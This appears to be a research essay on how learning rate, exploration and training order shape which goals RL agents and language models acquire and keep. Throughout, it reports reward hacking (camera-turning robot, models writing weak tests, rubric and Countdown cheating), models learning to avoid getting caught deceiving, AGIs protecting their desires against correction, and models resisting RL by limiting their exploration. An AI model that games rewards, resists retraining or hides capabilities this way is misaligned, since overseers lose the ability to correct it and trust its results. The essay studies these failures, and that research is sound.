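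A low learning rate, α, delays the drift of learned goals but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1.0 when its camera sees a clean floor and 1.25 when the camera faces a blank wall, which looks cleaner than any floor. The robot starts out valuing cleaning at 1.0 and turning the camera at zero, but it sometimes knocks the camera toward the wall by accident. At an α of 0.1, it comes to prefer turning the camera after 16 accidents. This takes 161 accidents at 0.01 and 1,609 at 0.001, and only an α of zero prevents it.

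Experiments with language models show a similar pattern in test scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers used a grading rubric to reward a model during training on medical questions, and tracked a proxy score and a "gold" score meant to reflect real quality. Both rose until around step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall. The proxy score kept rising, to 72 per cent, but by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

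Stopping training in time can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for this kind of exploitation, which the researchers used to decide when to stop. The resulting model did much better than one trained without the detector, and it also beat one trained with the usual safeguard, a penalty for departing too far from the original model's behaviour.

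### Whether the intended goal comes first

Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning. It works when the true pattern in the data is simple and the model learns it before the noise. For early stopping to keep an AGI's desires close to the intended goal, that goal would likewise have to be simpler than the loopholes, and the agent would have to learn it before them.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued for something like this in 2020. He described an agent that could learn either human values or a more complicated concept, the details of how people collected the training data. The more complicated concept fits the data better, but some pressure towards simplicity, such as noise in the data, might leave the agent with human values.

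Byrnes doubts that the goals people want an agent to learn are simpler than the nearby goals they don't want. If an agent is supposed to learn not to mislead people, for example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure that the agent would learn the second one first, because it is punished when the other person notices and gets annoyed. It would then be learning the wrong goal from the first update, and stopping early would preserve that goal. He therefore thinks that stopping all learning at once is too crude, and he prefers schemes that block some updates and allow others.

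A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that the agent need not acquire a desire to avoid getting caught, because an agent that plans well will discover that undetected deception helps with whatever else it wants. Byrnes replies that both can happen, just as a marathon runner might avoid stubbing a toe because an injury would slow them down, or simply because it hurts. If the commenter is right, the timing of the freeze matters less, since the deception would come from planning, which continues after the desires stop updating.

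The rise and later fall in the scores from *Rubric Dropout* could have two explanations. The model may have first learned to give good medical answers and later learned to score well on the rubric. Or it may have been learning to score well on the rubric from the start, and needed 240 steps to become good enough at it for this aim to conflict with giving good answers. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to give the model forced choices between good answers and high-scoring ones before step 240.

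### What frozen desires depend on

Byrnes calls the opposite mistake under-sculpting and sees two dangers in it. The first, which he considers minor, is path-dependence. An agent whose desires closely fit its reward function is at least somewhat predictable, because anyone can look at the function and ask what would score highly. An agent whose desires stopped changing early keeps the ones it had by then, which may depend on its training environment or even on the random numbers that started its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one case of path-dependence, in which the order of training objectives affected which features of a goal agents valued.

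A freeze would also preserve contradictions in the agent's desires. Byrnes's desire-editing demon works by crude rules, and in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he expects it to leave an agent with desires that don't quite fit together. The agent might then find the same plan appealing or repellent depending on how it thinks about it.

He considers changing concepts a major danger. Suppose engineers find the concept of human flourishing inside an AGI, make it strongly desirable and stop further updates to that desirability. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, which will shift as the AGI learns more. Eventually the AGI will face a choice where those associations conflict. A person in that position thinks it over and consults their own innate reactions. An AGI without human-like social instincts might form a preference more or less at random, or reject every option.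 It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When someone asks whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to apply easily to any situation. Another commenter answers that Anthropic's Claude models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes agrees that current language models are basically fine, but he attributes this to their imitation of human writing, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to rely on.

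Neuroscientists study a milder change of this kind. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in a network's internal codes for a task without any change in how well it performs the task. Performance can stay constant if whatever reads the codes changes along with them, but a frozen desire would not change. Suppose the desire values each object by how closely its code lines up with one fixed direction. The charger's code lies along that direction and has a value of 1, and a doormat's code lies at right angles to it and has a value of 0. If later learning turns both codes by 50 degrees, swinging the doormat's towards the fixed direction, the charger's value drops to 0.64 and the doormat's rises to 0.77, so their ranking reverses even though α is zero.

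A designer could try to freeze the concepts as well. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compared ways of protecting old knowledge in artificial networks. Strong elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to connections that mattered for earlier tasks, almost stopped the internal codes from moving but limited what the network could learn afterwards. Tying the codes for the first task directly to their old positions also limited later learning. A gentler method, which constrained only the network's outputs, allowed moderate drift.

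Under-sculpting and over-sculpting can also occur together, as the commenter who disputed Byrnes's account of deception points out, so there may be no safe time to stop learning. The cleaning robot could learn to prefer turning the camera before its idea of a clean floor is precise enough to carry over to a carpeted house.

### Networks that stop learning on their own

So far, α has described how much an agent learns from each experience. But a large neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn even if the designer never changes α. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

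In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, for 2,000 pairs in all. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on the early tasks. Later tasks were no harder, but by the end the networks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, at every learning rate tested. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a rate of 0.01 gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy later fell below the linear model's. At 0.001 and 0.0001, accuracy rose for a while before declining, and at 0.1 training broke down after a few tasks.

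The team also trained a simulated ant to walk by reinforcement learning. With constant floor friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed every attempt, and most units in its network had become inactive. Penalising large connection weights reduced the damage, but the weights became so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. The best remedy combined a slight weight penalty with continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

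An ant that can't walk has lost a skill, but the experiment does not show whether its preferences changed. Loss of plasticity could still make a brain-like agent's desires stop changing early, without anyone planning it. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that loss of plasticity in the critic held back training more than loss in any other part of the agent. The critic is the closest thing such an agent has to desires, so its desires might stop responding to reward while its behaviour was still adapting. This is an inference from experiments on learning speed.

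Early experience may also have too much influence. Many agents store their experiences and learn from random samples of them. Because the store fills gradually, the agent revisits its first experiences more often than later ones and can overfit to them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. This "primacy bias" can make an agent path-dependent even when no one has frozen anything.

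Noise and exploration also affect plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added controlled noise to simulated control tasks and found that it could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy conditions, unstable value estimates became a bigger problem than plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost. A designer who changes the exploration setting may therefore also change how well the agent learns later, even if α stays the same.

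Larger networks keep their ability to learn for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*) trained language models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at this, but a model ten times larger trained for about 6.7 times longer before the decline began. By extrapolation, a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after training on about 1.8 trillion words or word fragments. The three smallest models also declined when they saw all the languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The effect was fairly small, though, and the larger models first became better at learning Vietnamese.

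### Forgotten or out of reach

The half-life formula treats each value as a separate entry in a table. In a neural network, outcomes share connections, so learning about one can disturb the others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a test in which training a language model on medical questions cut its accuracy at school mathematics by 32.5 percentage points. Choosing the medical examples more carefully reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

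A drop like this need not mean that the knowledge is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a network two sets of invented biographies, then trained it only on new ones whose answers overlapped with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered during this training, and then slowly eroded. The new facts had shifted the network's codes for all the old facts in the same direction, which disrupted recall of the first set but left most of the differences between its facts intact. As the network mastered the new facts one by one, training reversed most of that shared shift. Smaller changes to the codes for individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall of both simply declined.

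*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports a similar gap for skills. As language models learned a third task, their unaided performance on the second fell to zero. At that point they could still do 77 to 84 per cent of the second task when given the correct cue for the skill, but with further training the cue stopped working too.

Neither experiment measured goals. If goals behave the same way, an agent could return to a goal it appeared to have dropped, without any new reward for it. A single forced choice soon after retraining would then be misleading, and an experimenter would need to repeat the test over time, with and without reminders of the old training. The brain may be less prone to catastrophic forgetting. Mei and colleagues note that studies of healthy people rarely report it. The nearest parallels come from patients with amnesia and from motor skills, where learning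 a new sport can interfere with a similar one.

*Value Drifts* (2025), by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, comes closest of any study to separating values from skills. The researchers asked language models 550 questions on contested topics, such as immigration, at many points during training and recorded whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. The first stage of training, in which the models imitated example answers, set most of these stances, often very early. One model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and the shift was essentially complete after 9 per cent of that stage. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall, so such tests would not have revealed the change.

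The next stage, which trained the models to prefer some answers over others, usually changed the stances much less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data mostly expressed the same values, so the training did little to favor one stance over another. When the team built data in which the two kinds of answer expressed clearly different values, the stances changed. The models had therefore stayed adjustable, and an experimenter who wants to know whether an agent's goals have become fixed has to train it against those goals.

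## Exploration: which goals the agent discovers and how strongly it holds them

A reward can change what an agent wants only if the agent does something that earns it. The exploration setting affects which rewards the agent ever receives, so making the agent choose more randomly for a short time can permanently change its goals.

### A brief change with a lasting effect

Suppose the robot uses a charger that it values at 2. Nearby is a door it has never opened, and behind the door is a charger that gives a reward of 3. The robot values the door at zero. With the inverse temperature β at 4.6, the softmax rule gives it a 0.01 per cent chance of trying the door each time it chooses. Over 1,000 choices, the chance that it tries the door at least once is

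1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. If the designer lowers β to 1.47, the chance per choice rises to 5 per cent. Just 100 choices at that setting give a 99 per cent chance of at least one try.

When the designer restores β, the robot keeps the value it has learned for the door, so the lasting effect depends on how many times it went through. At a learning rate of 0.1, one visit raises the door's value only to 0.3, and the restored robot would choose the door just 0.04 per cent of the time. After 11 visits the value is 2.06 and the robot prefers the door. Each visit makes the next more likely, so 11 visits at the lower β take about 71 choices on average, and 100 choices are usually enough. After that, the robot keeps visiting even at the original β of 4.6. The door's value approaches 3, and the robot ends up choosing it 99 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.7, a single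 visit would have reversed the preference.

A tolerance range for exploration therefore has to include a duration. When the chance of discovery per choice is small, the overall risk depends on that chance multiplied by the number of choices, which was 0.1 in the first case and 5 in the second. A designer who wants to keep the risk of discovery below 1 per cent can allow 100 choices at the original β, but not even one at the lower β.

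The same arithmetic applies whether the door leads to a better charger or to something the designer never meant to reward, such as the blank wall that the cleaning robot learned to point its camera at.

### Rewards that agents found or missed

Language models provide some evidence on this, because researchers can count how often a model uses a known loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models to write code across 325 runs. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own weak tests and passing them. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole.

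That step could come earlier when the model wrote more answers to each problem during training. The team varied the number from 16 to 64. If one answer in 1,000 contains the trick, a batch of 16 includes it 1.6 per cent of the time and a batch of 64 includes it 6.2 per cent of the time. Writing more answers differs from choosing more randomly, but both give training more chances to find and reinforce something rare. The trick's initial frequency was a poor predictor by itself, since some models that rarely used it at first soon used it most of the time.

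An agent can also fail to discover a reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden bonus for one quirk at a time, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. The model took up the quirk in six of eight combinations of quirk and task, after 68 to 478 training steps. It never did in the other two, although the bonus was available throughout. The researchers suspect that the model produced those quirks too rarely for training to reinforce them. Quirks that tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, perhaps because the ordinary reward for good answers also reinforced them.

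*Countdown-Code* (2026) separates finding a trick from using it. One model discovered how to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A larger model learned to cheat only after the researchers trained it on examples, but it then cheated more, peaking at about 96 per cent compared with 60 per cent for the smaller model. The researchers also varied the temperature (1/β for the model's choice of words) after training. The larger model cheated 96.3 per cent of the time when it always picked the most likely word and 85.0 per cent at a temperature of 1. The smaller model's rate barely changed. Changing the temperature after training therefore affected how consistently the models cheated, but did not stop either from cheating.

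None of these studies gave the models a forced choice between goals in a new situation, so they show which behaviour took over but not what the models had come to value. Studies that vary the temperature during training mostly measure performance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while 1.2 worked better. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), Dang, Lan and colleagues let the training algorithm adjust the temperature as it went, which improved scores on five sets of mathematics problems.

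### Paying an agent to explore

A designer can encourage an agent to explore by adding a reward bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, rather than by making its choices more random. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested two such bonuses in a grid with an invisible path. An agent that steps off the path returns to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.

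In one version, each step off the path carried a penalty of slightly less than 0.01, and the reward for success was 1. Following the path was still the best policy. But without a bonus, all six types of network had a success rate of zero at the end of training, because they had settled into staying still. With neither the penalty nor a bonus, the five types that had a memory had succeeded 14 to 20 per cent of the time, so the small penalty was enough to prevent them from learning to seek the large reward. With the penalty and either bonus, those five succeeded between 13 and 59 per cent of the time.

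However, a novelty bonus changes the reward function, and neither bonus is potential-based shaping, so either could change which policy is best. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded each correct step along the path, one of the bonuses lowered success for four of the five networks with memory.

Rewarding randomness itself has a similar risk, as with the robot that preferred the room with two weaker chargers. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this reward can also steer an agent away from good options that require precision, such as a difficult quadcopter manoeuvre.

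An exploration setting can sometimes be changed a good deal without clearly affecting how well the agent pursues its goal. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) describes an agent that weighs reaching a preferred region against gaining information. In three simple control problems, changing the setting that balances the two from 0.1 to 1 made no clear difference to how much time the agent spent in that region. It succeeded with all six random seeds at every value the researchers tried in that range. But the researchers specified the preferred region, so the experiment tested how well the agent pursued a goal and could not have revealed a change in the goal.

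### How bad luck hides a better option

The charger behind the door always gives 3. If its rewards varied, a few bad visits could leave the robot with a low estimate of the charger's value that it rarely tests. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and *The road not taken*, a review of research on people, argues that it helps bad first impressions last. If someone seems unfriendly and we avoid them, we never find out whether the next conversation would have gone well.

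For one simple case, mathematics gives an exact limit on β. Toyokawa and colleagues (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over a very long run, a softmax learner chooses the worse, safe option more than half of the time if

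α(β + 1) > 2

The ranking reverses when β exceeds 19 at a learning rate α of 0.1, and when β exceeds 3 at an α of 0.5.

The result follows from how much a learned value fluctuates. After each visit to the risky option, the robot's estimate v of its value is scattered around the true average of 1.5 with variance α/(2 − α). The robot then makes, on average, 1 + exp(−β(v − 1)) choices until it next picks that option. When v is low, this wait becomes extremely long, so rare unlucky estimates have a large effect on the average:

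average wait = 1 + exp[−0.5·β + β²·α / (2(2 − α))]

If the average wait is more than two choices, the robot picks the risky option less than half the time. That happens when the exponent is positive, which gives the limit above. With β at 5, the robot picks the better option 86 per cent of the time if α is 0.1, but only 16 per cent of the time if α is 0.5. A designer who finds a safe β at one learning rate therefore cannot assume it is safe at another.

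A burst of extra exploration has no permanent effect here. It sends the robot back to the risky option and corrects the estimate, but after β returns to normal, another run of bad luck can drive the robot away again. In the long run, its choices depend only on its current α and β. The effect of opening the door lasted because the charger behind it never gave less reward than the robot expected.

In simulations by Toyokawa and colleagues, learners who partly copied each other were less likely to get stuck with the safe option, because copying led them to sample the risky one again. The behaviour of 585 people in online experiments fitted this pattern.

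### Declining to find out

An agent that can plan might leave a door closed because it knows what is behind it, not out of ignorance like the robot. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He expects that smoking would be rewarding and would leave him with a desire he doesn't want. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It requires an agent to understand how its own desires change and to act on that knowledge in advance.

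This can be good or bad for the designer, because an AGI might avoid situations that would corrupt desires the designer likes, or ones that would correct desires the designer dislikes.

Byrnes expects AGIs to want to protect their desires by default, at least when those desires concern the distant future. He imagines someone midway through a years-long project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. They would refuse because taking it would ruin the project. Besides avoiding such changes, an AGI might be able to protect its desires more directly, for example by changing its own learning rate or building a way to inspect and undo updates to them.

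He does not think this is inevitable, because people resist brainwashing but are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, which they attribute to being older and wiser. This suggests that an intelligent agent can have other desires that make some changes welcome, although cynics may say that people are rationalising something they could not prevent.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can already resist reinforcement learning by limiting their own exploration.

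If such an agent chooses by something like softmax, its restraint depends heavily on β. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to try something it wants to avoid, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each time. Its chance of giving in at least once is about 1 per cent. Halving β takes the square root of the odds, which raises the chance each time to about 1 in 100 and the chance of giving in at least once to about 63 per cent. The agent would still refuse 99 times out of 100, so a short test would probably show nothing unusual. But if one try is enough to create a strong new desire, most such agents would acquire it. An agent that understood this would have a reason to object to the change in β.

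### Goals learned one after another

The most detailed evidence on how earlier goals affect later ones comes from Jason Brown and Edward Young's maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to find a coloured shape in randomly generated mazes of eight by eight squares. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its target and lost 0.1 for every other step.

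The targets were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in red, blue or black. Twelve agents each trained on a single target for 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for another 3 million steps on a second target, which was red or black. That gave 108 agents with one or two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained in a maze with a second object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

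Brown and Young measured the agents' learned preferences with forced choices. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and put every possible pair into mazes. This gave 276 test environments, and each agent had 100 attempts in each. Training had never rewarded choosing one such object over another, so the agents' choices could have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry preference scores to three quarters of the object pairs, then used the scores to predict which object an agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time. Each agent therefore gave each object a nearly fixed value, including objects it had never seen in training.

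Shapes generally influenced the agents' choices more than colours did, and crosses had the strongest influence of all. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses of any colour, while one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest influence.

Values from the first stage persisted through three million steps of training on a different target, even though the old goal no longer earned any reward. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to others. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first target scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

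When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature even more and learned to value the new target's other feature less. An agent that learned to seek a different red shape before training on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on a red cross from the start. It could find the new target by looking for red, so it had little need to learn about its shape. The order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences substantially. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the targets had nothing in common.

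The order of training also mattered less overall than having trained on both targets. A model of the agents' preferences that ignored the order of the stages predicted the preferred object 87.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for a model that included the order and 77.3 per cent for one that used only the last stage.

Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of targets, so chance may account for some of the differences between individual agents. The broad patterns are more reliable because they are averages over many agents. All the agents used the same entropy bonus, 0.01, so the experiment could not show how exploration affects persistence.

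### Randomness and the strength of a goal

Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model of how the agents acquired their preferences, and it does make a prediction about randomness. Each feature has a value, and the value v of an object depends on the values of its features. An agent alone in a maze with its target reaches it with probability

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−v)]

Training changes the feature values so as to increase

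J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The first term rewards success. The second rewards randomness, because the entropy h is greatest when the agent is equally likely to succeed and fail, and τ (tau) is the weight on it. A higher τ therefore corresponds to a lower β. To find where training stops, Brown and Young worked out how J changes with p:

dJ/dp = 1 + τ·ln[(1 − p)/p] = 1 − τ·v

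The last step uses ln[(1 − p)/p] = −v. Training raises v when it is below 1/τ and lowers it when it is above 1/τ, so with enough training the target's value settles at exactly 1/τ.

At a τ of 0.25, the target's value settles at 4 and the agent reaches the target 98 per cent of the time. At a τ of 0.1, the value settles at 10 and the agent nearly always succeeds. Their success rates are almost the same, but the second agent holds its goal two and a half times as strongly, which matters once it has a choice between goals.

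For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. An agent trains on a red cross with τ at 0.25 until the red cross is worth 4. Red and cross contribute equally, so each ends up worth 2. Then the agent trains on a red diamond, which is already worth 2 because it is red. If τ is still 0.25, training has to add another 2, which it splits equally between red and diamond. Red rises to 3, diamond to 1, and cross stays at 2.

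The agent now reaches red diamonds reliably, but given a choice between a red cross, worth 5, and a red diamond, worth 4, it chooses the cross 73 per cent of the time under the softmax rule. If the designer lowers τ to 0.1 for the second stage, the target's value has to rise by 8 instead of 2, and the agent ends up choosing the diamond 88 per cent of the time.

| τ in the second stage | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Choice between a red cross and a red diamond |
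|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Cross, 88% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cross, 73% |
| 0.167 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Even |
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Diamond, 88% |

The preference switches at a τ of 1/6, or about 0.167. More generally, the agent in this example prefers the newer goal if τ in the second stage is less than two thirds of its value in the first. At a τ of 0.5, the agent learns nothing about diamonds, because red alone already makes the target worth 1/τ. Above 0.5, the model oddly predicts that training an agent to reach red diamonds gives it a slight aversion to diamonds.

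The older goal has an advantage because the two targets share a colour. If the second target were a blue diamond, both targets would end up worth 4 at the same τ, and the agent would choose evenly between them. Any reduction in τ would then favour the newer goal and any increase would favour the older one, so there would be no room to change τ.

In this model, further training can undo the effect of a temporary change in τ. Suppose the designer trains the agent on red diamonds at a τ of 0.1, then restores τ to 0.25. If training stops there, the agent keeps its preference for the diamond. If training on red diamonds continues, the target's value falls from 10 back to 4, the diamond's share falls to 1, and the agent prefers the cross again. The robot that went through the door would not revert, because further visits only confirmed what it had learned.

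All of this is a prediction to test. Brown and Young fitted a single value of τ, 0.698, to describe the choices of all 298 agents. This τ differs from the entropy bonus of 0.01 that they used in training, because the bonus applied to every move an agent made, while τ applies to whether it reaches its target. The example also assumes that the values have fully settled, whereas the fitted model takes only 100 small steps in each stage.

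The equal feature strengths are also a simplification, but a fairly harmless one. With the strengths and starting values that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, and the same assumption that values settle, the agent chooses the cross 85 per cent of the time when τ is 0.25 in both stages, and the diamond 85 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1 in the second stage. The preference switches when τ in the second stage is about 0.14.

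An experimenter could test the prediction by repeating the second stage with several entropy bonuses, training multiple agents at each, and then offering them red crosses and red diamonds. If the model is right, agents trained with a smaller bonus should be more attached to the diamond.

The result might depend on whether the agent has to discover the new goal. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent was very likely to find it, because only one object gave a reward and the old target was usually absent. If red crosses still gave a reward and were always within reach, an agent with a small entropy bonus might keep going to them and rarely try a diamond. Less randomness would then protect the old goal, the opposite of what the model predicts, so the experimenter would need to test both kinds of maze.

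## Changing the settings after learning: an artificial agent and patients on dopamine drugs

A designer might want to change a trained agent's settings temporarily, perhaps to make it more cautious. *Mood Manifolds*, by Fumarola and Ruan, describes a game-playing agent built for this purpose. The researchers named three numbers outside its neural network after dopamine and serotonin. Adjusting these numbers is supposed to shift the agent between impulsive and cautious behaviour without changing its learned weights. Drugs that act on dopamine make a similar but much less controlled change in people with Parkinson's disease, and some patients begin to gamble or shop compulsively after they start taking them.

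### Three numbers in a maze game

Like the agents in CoinRun, this one has an actor and a critic. Both use a small network that sees an 11-by-11 patch of the maze around the agent and compresses it into 256 numbers. During training, the three added numbers alter the reward r, the prediction error δ and the updates to the actor's weights θ (theta):

r′ = r − k_risk · danger(next)

δ′ = k_DA · [r′ + γ·V(next) − V(previous)]

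θ := θ + α · [δ′ · ∇log π(move) + k_ent · ∇H]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must change to increase whatever follows it. The last line therefore makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. It also raises H, the entropy of the agent's choices, by an amount that depends on k_ent. The critic also learns from δ′.

k_ent is an exploration bonus, and k_risk adds a penalty to the reward function for being near danger. The dopamine number, k_DA, works like a learning rate. In these equations, setting it to 4 has the same effect on the actor as multiplying α by 4 and dividing k_ent by 4. The discount factor stays at 0.99 throughout, so serotonin does not control patience here, unlike in Doya's mapping.

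The main test was Pac-Mind, a game set in a maze of 20 by 20 cells with four ghosts. A pellet gives a reward of 1. A power pellet gives 10 and makes the ghosts vulnerable for 40 steps, during which catching one gives 50. If a ghost catches the agent, the agent loses 100 and the game ends. The danger signal is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps to the nearest dangerous ghost. In a second game, MiniHack HazardRooms, the agent has to reach an amulet without stepping on lava or spikes.

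Fumarola and Ruan tried k_DA at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4; k_ent at 0, 0.02 and 0.05; and k_risk at 0, 0.2 and 1. They trained new agents for each of the 36 combinations, with five random seeds and 50,000 games per agent. The Pac-Mind figures below come from *Mood Swings*, their summary of the study, and the MiniHack figures come from the full paper.

| Setting (k_DA, k_ent, k_risk) | Pac-Mind: average return | Pac-Mind: collisions | MiniHack: average return | MiniHack: deaths |
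|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 0, 0) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine (4, 0, 0) | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
| High serotonin (1, 0.05, 1) | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
| Both high (4, 0.05, 1) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

Across all 36 settings in Pac-Mind, agents that earned more also collided more. The caution came from k_risk, which on its own cut collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent and increased the agent's average distance from the nearest ghost from 3.1 to 5.2 cells. Raising k_ent alone made the agent's choices more random but no safer.

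The dopamine result is harder to explain. A higher k_DA, like a higher learning rate, should not change where values settle, yet the researchers report larger learned values, both positive and negative, at a k_DA of 4. They also trained the agents with Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of its usual size and so nearly cancels any constant multiplier. Because they also capped very large updates, k_DA could still have had some effect, but it is surprising that it tripled deaths in MiniHack.

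### Whether the agent's goals changed

Changing k_risk can reverse the agent's ranking of two options. Suppose the agent has to spend three steps beside a ghost to fetch a pellet. The danger signal there is 1/2, so the total penalty is 1.5 × k_risk, and the reward for the pellet is 1. Ignoring discounting, the chance of capture and the small penalties elsewhere, the trip stops being worthwhile once k_risk exceeds about 0.67. An agent trained at 0.2 should therefore fetch the pellet, while one trained at 1 should leave it. This is goal drift caused by a change in the reward function, as when a designer strengthens one drive.

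The ranking may have stayed the same for larger rewards. In the example paths that Fumarola and Ruan drew, the impulsive and cautious agents both headed for the same power pellet, but the cautious one took a long detour around the ghost. The study did not include forced choices between a reward near a ghost and a smaller one in a safe place, which would show where the ranking reverses.

The researchers trained separate agents at each of the 36 settings, so the comparison shows how the settings affect which goals an agent acquires. They changed the settings after learning in only one demonstration, where they trained an agent at the high-dopamine setting and switched it to the high-serotonin one after 100 steps of a game. They report that within tens of steps the agent chose actions more randomly and kept further from the ghosts, although its weights had not changed.

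This doesn't fit the published equations, in which all three numbers affect only learning, so changing them cannot alter the agent's choice probabilities while the weights stay fixed. The graph's caption describes its curves as illustrative, and the researchers did not switch the numbers back, so the demonstration provides no evidence that such a change can be reversed.

Their conference talk, *Knobs of the Mind* (2025), describes a different version, in which the network is frozen after training and k_ent acts at the moment of choice. The agent picks each move with a probability proportional to

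exp[(z + η·A) / τ], where τ = exp(k_ent)

Here z is the actor's learned preference for the move, A is the critic's estimate of its advantage, and η (eta) sets how much the critic counts. The talk covers values of k_ent from −2 to 2, which correspond to temperatures from about 0.14 to 7.4. The formula implies that changing k_ent while the weights are frozen affects only how existing goals are expressed, as with β in the trained robot. Restoring k_ent therefore brings back exactly the old probabilities.

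In the talk's equations, k_DA and k_risk still act only during training. Fumarola and Ruan report that removing k_risk raised collisions from 2.5 to 11.7 per cent. Under those equations, this could happen only if Fumarola and Ruan removed k_risk before training the network.

### Evidence for and against an action

In theories of the brain, dopamine has a more direct role in choice. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, contains two main kinds of cell. Those with D1 receptors promote an action and become more active when dopamine rises, while those with D2 receptors hold the action back and become more active when dopamine falls.

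The Opponent Actor Learning model, or OpAL, turns this arrangement into equations, which Jaskir, Frank and Liljeholm (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, set out and extend. A critic learns the expected reward V of each action. Two actors learn from the same prediction error, one storing a weight G ("Go") for evidence in favour of the action and the other a weight N ("NoGo") for evidence against it:

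δ = r − V

V := V + α_c·δ

G := G + α·G·δ

N := N − α·N·δ

Each actor's update is proportional to its current weight, so strong weights change fastest. The two actors can have different learning rates, but α is the same for both here. When the agent chooses, it combines the weights into one score and applies softmax to the scores:

Act = β · [(1 + ρ)·G − (1 − ρ)·N]

The number ρ (rho) is the dopamine level, and 0 is the balanced state. Raising ρ gives more weight to the evidence for each action and less to the evidence against it.

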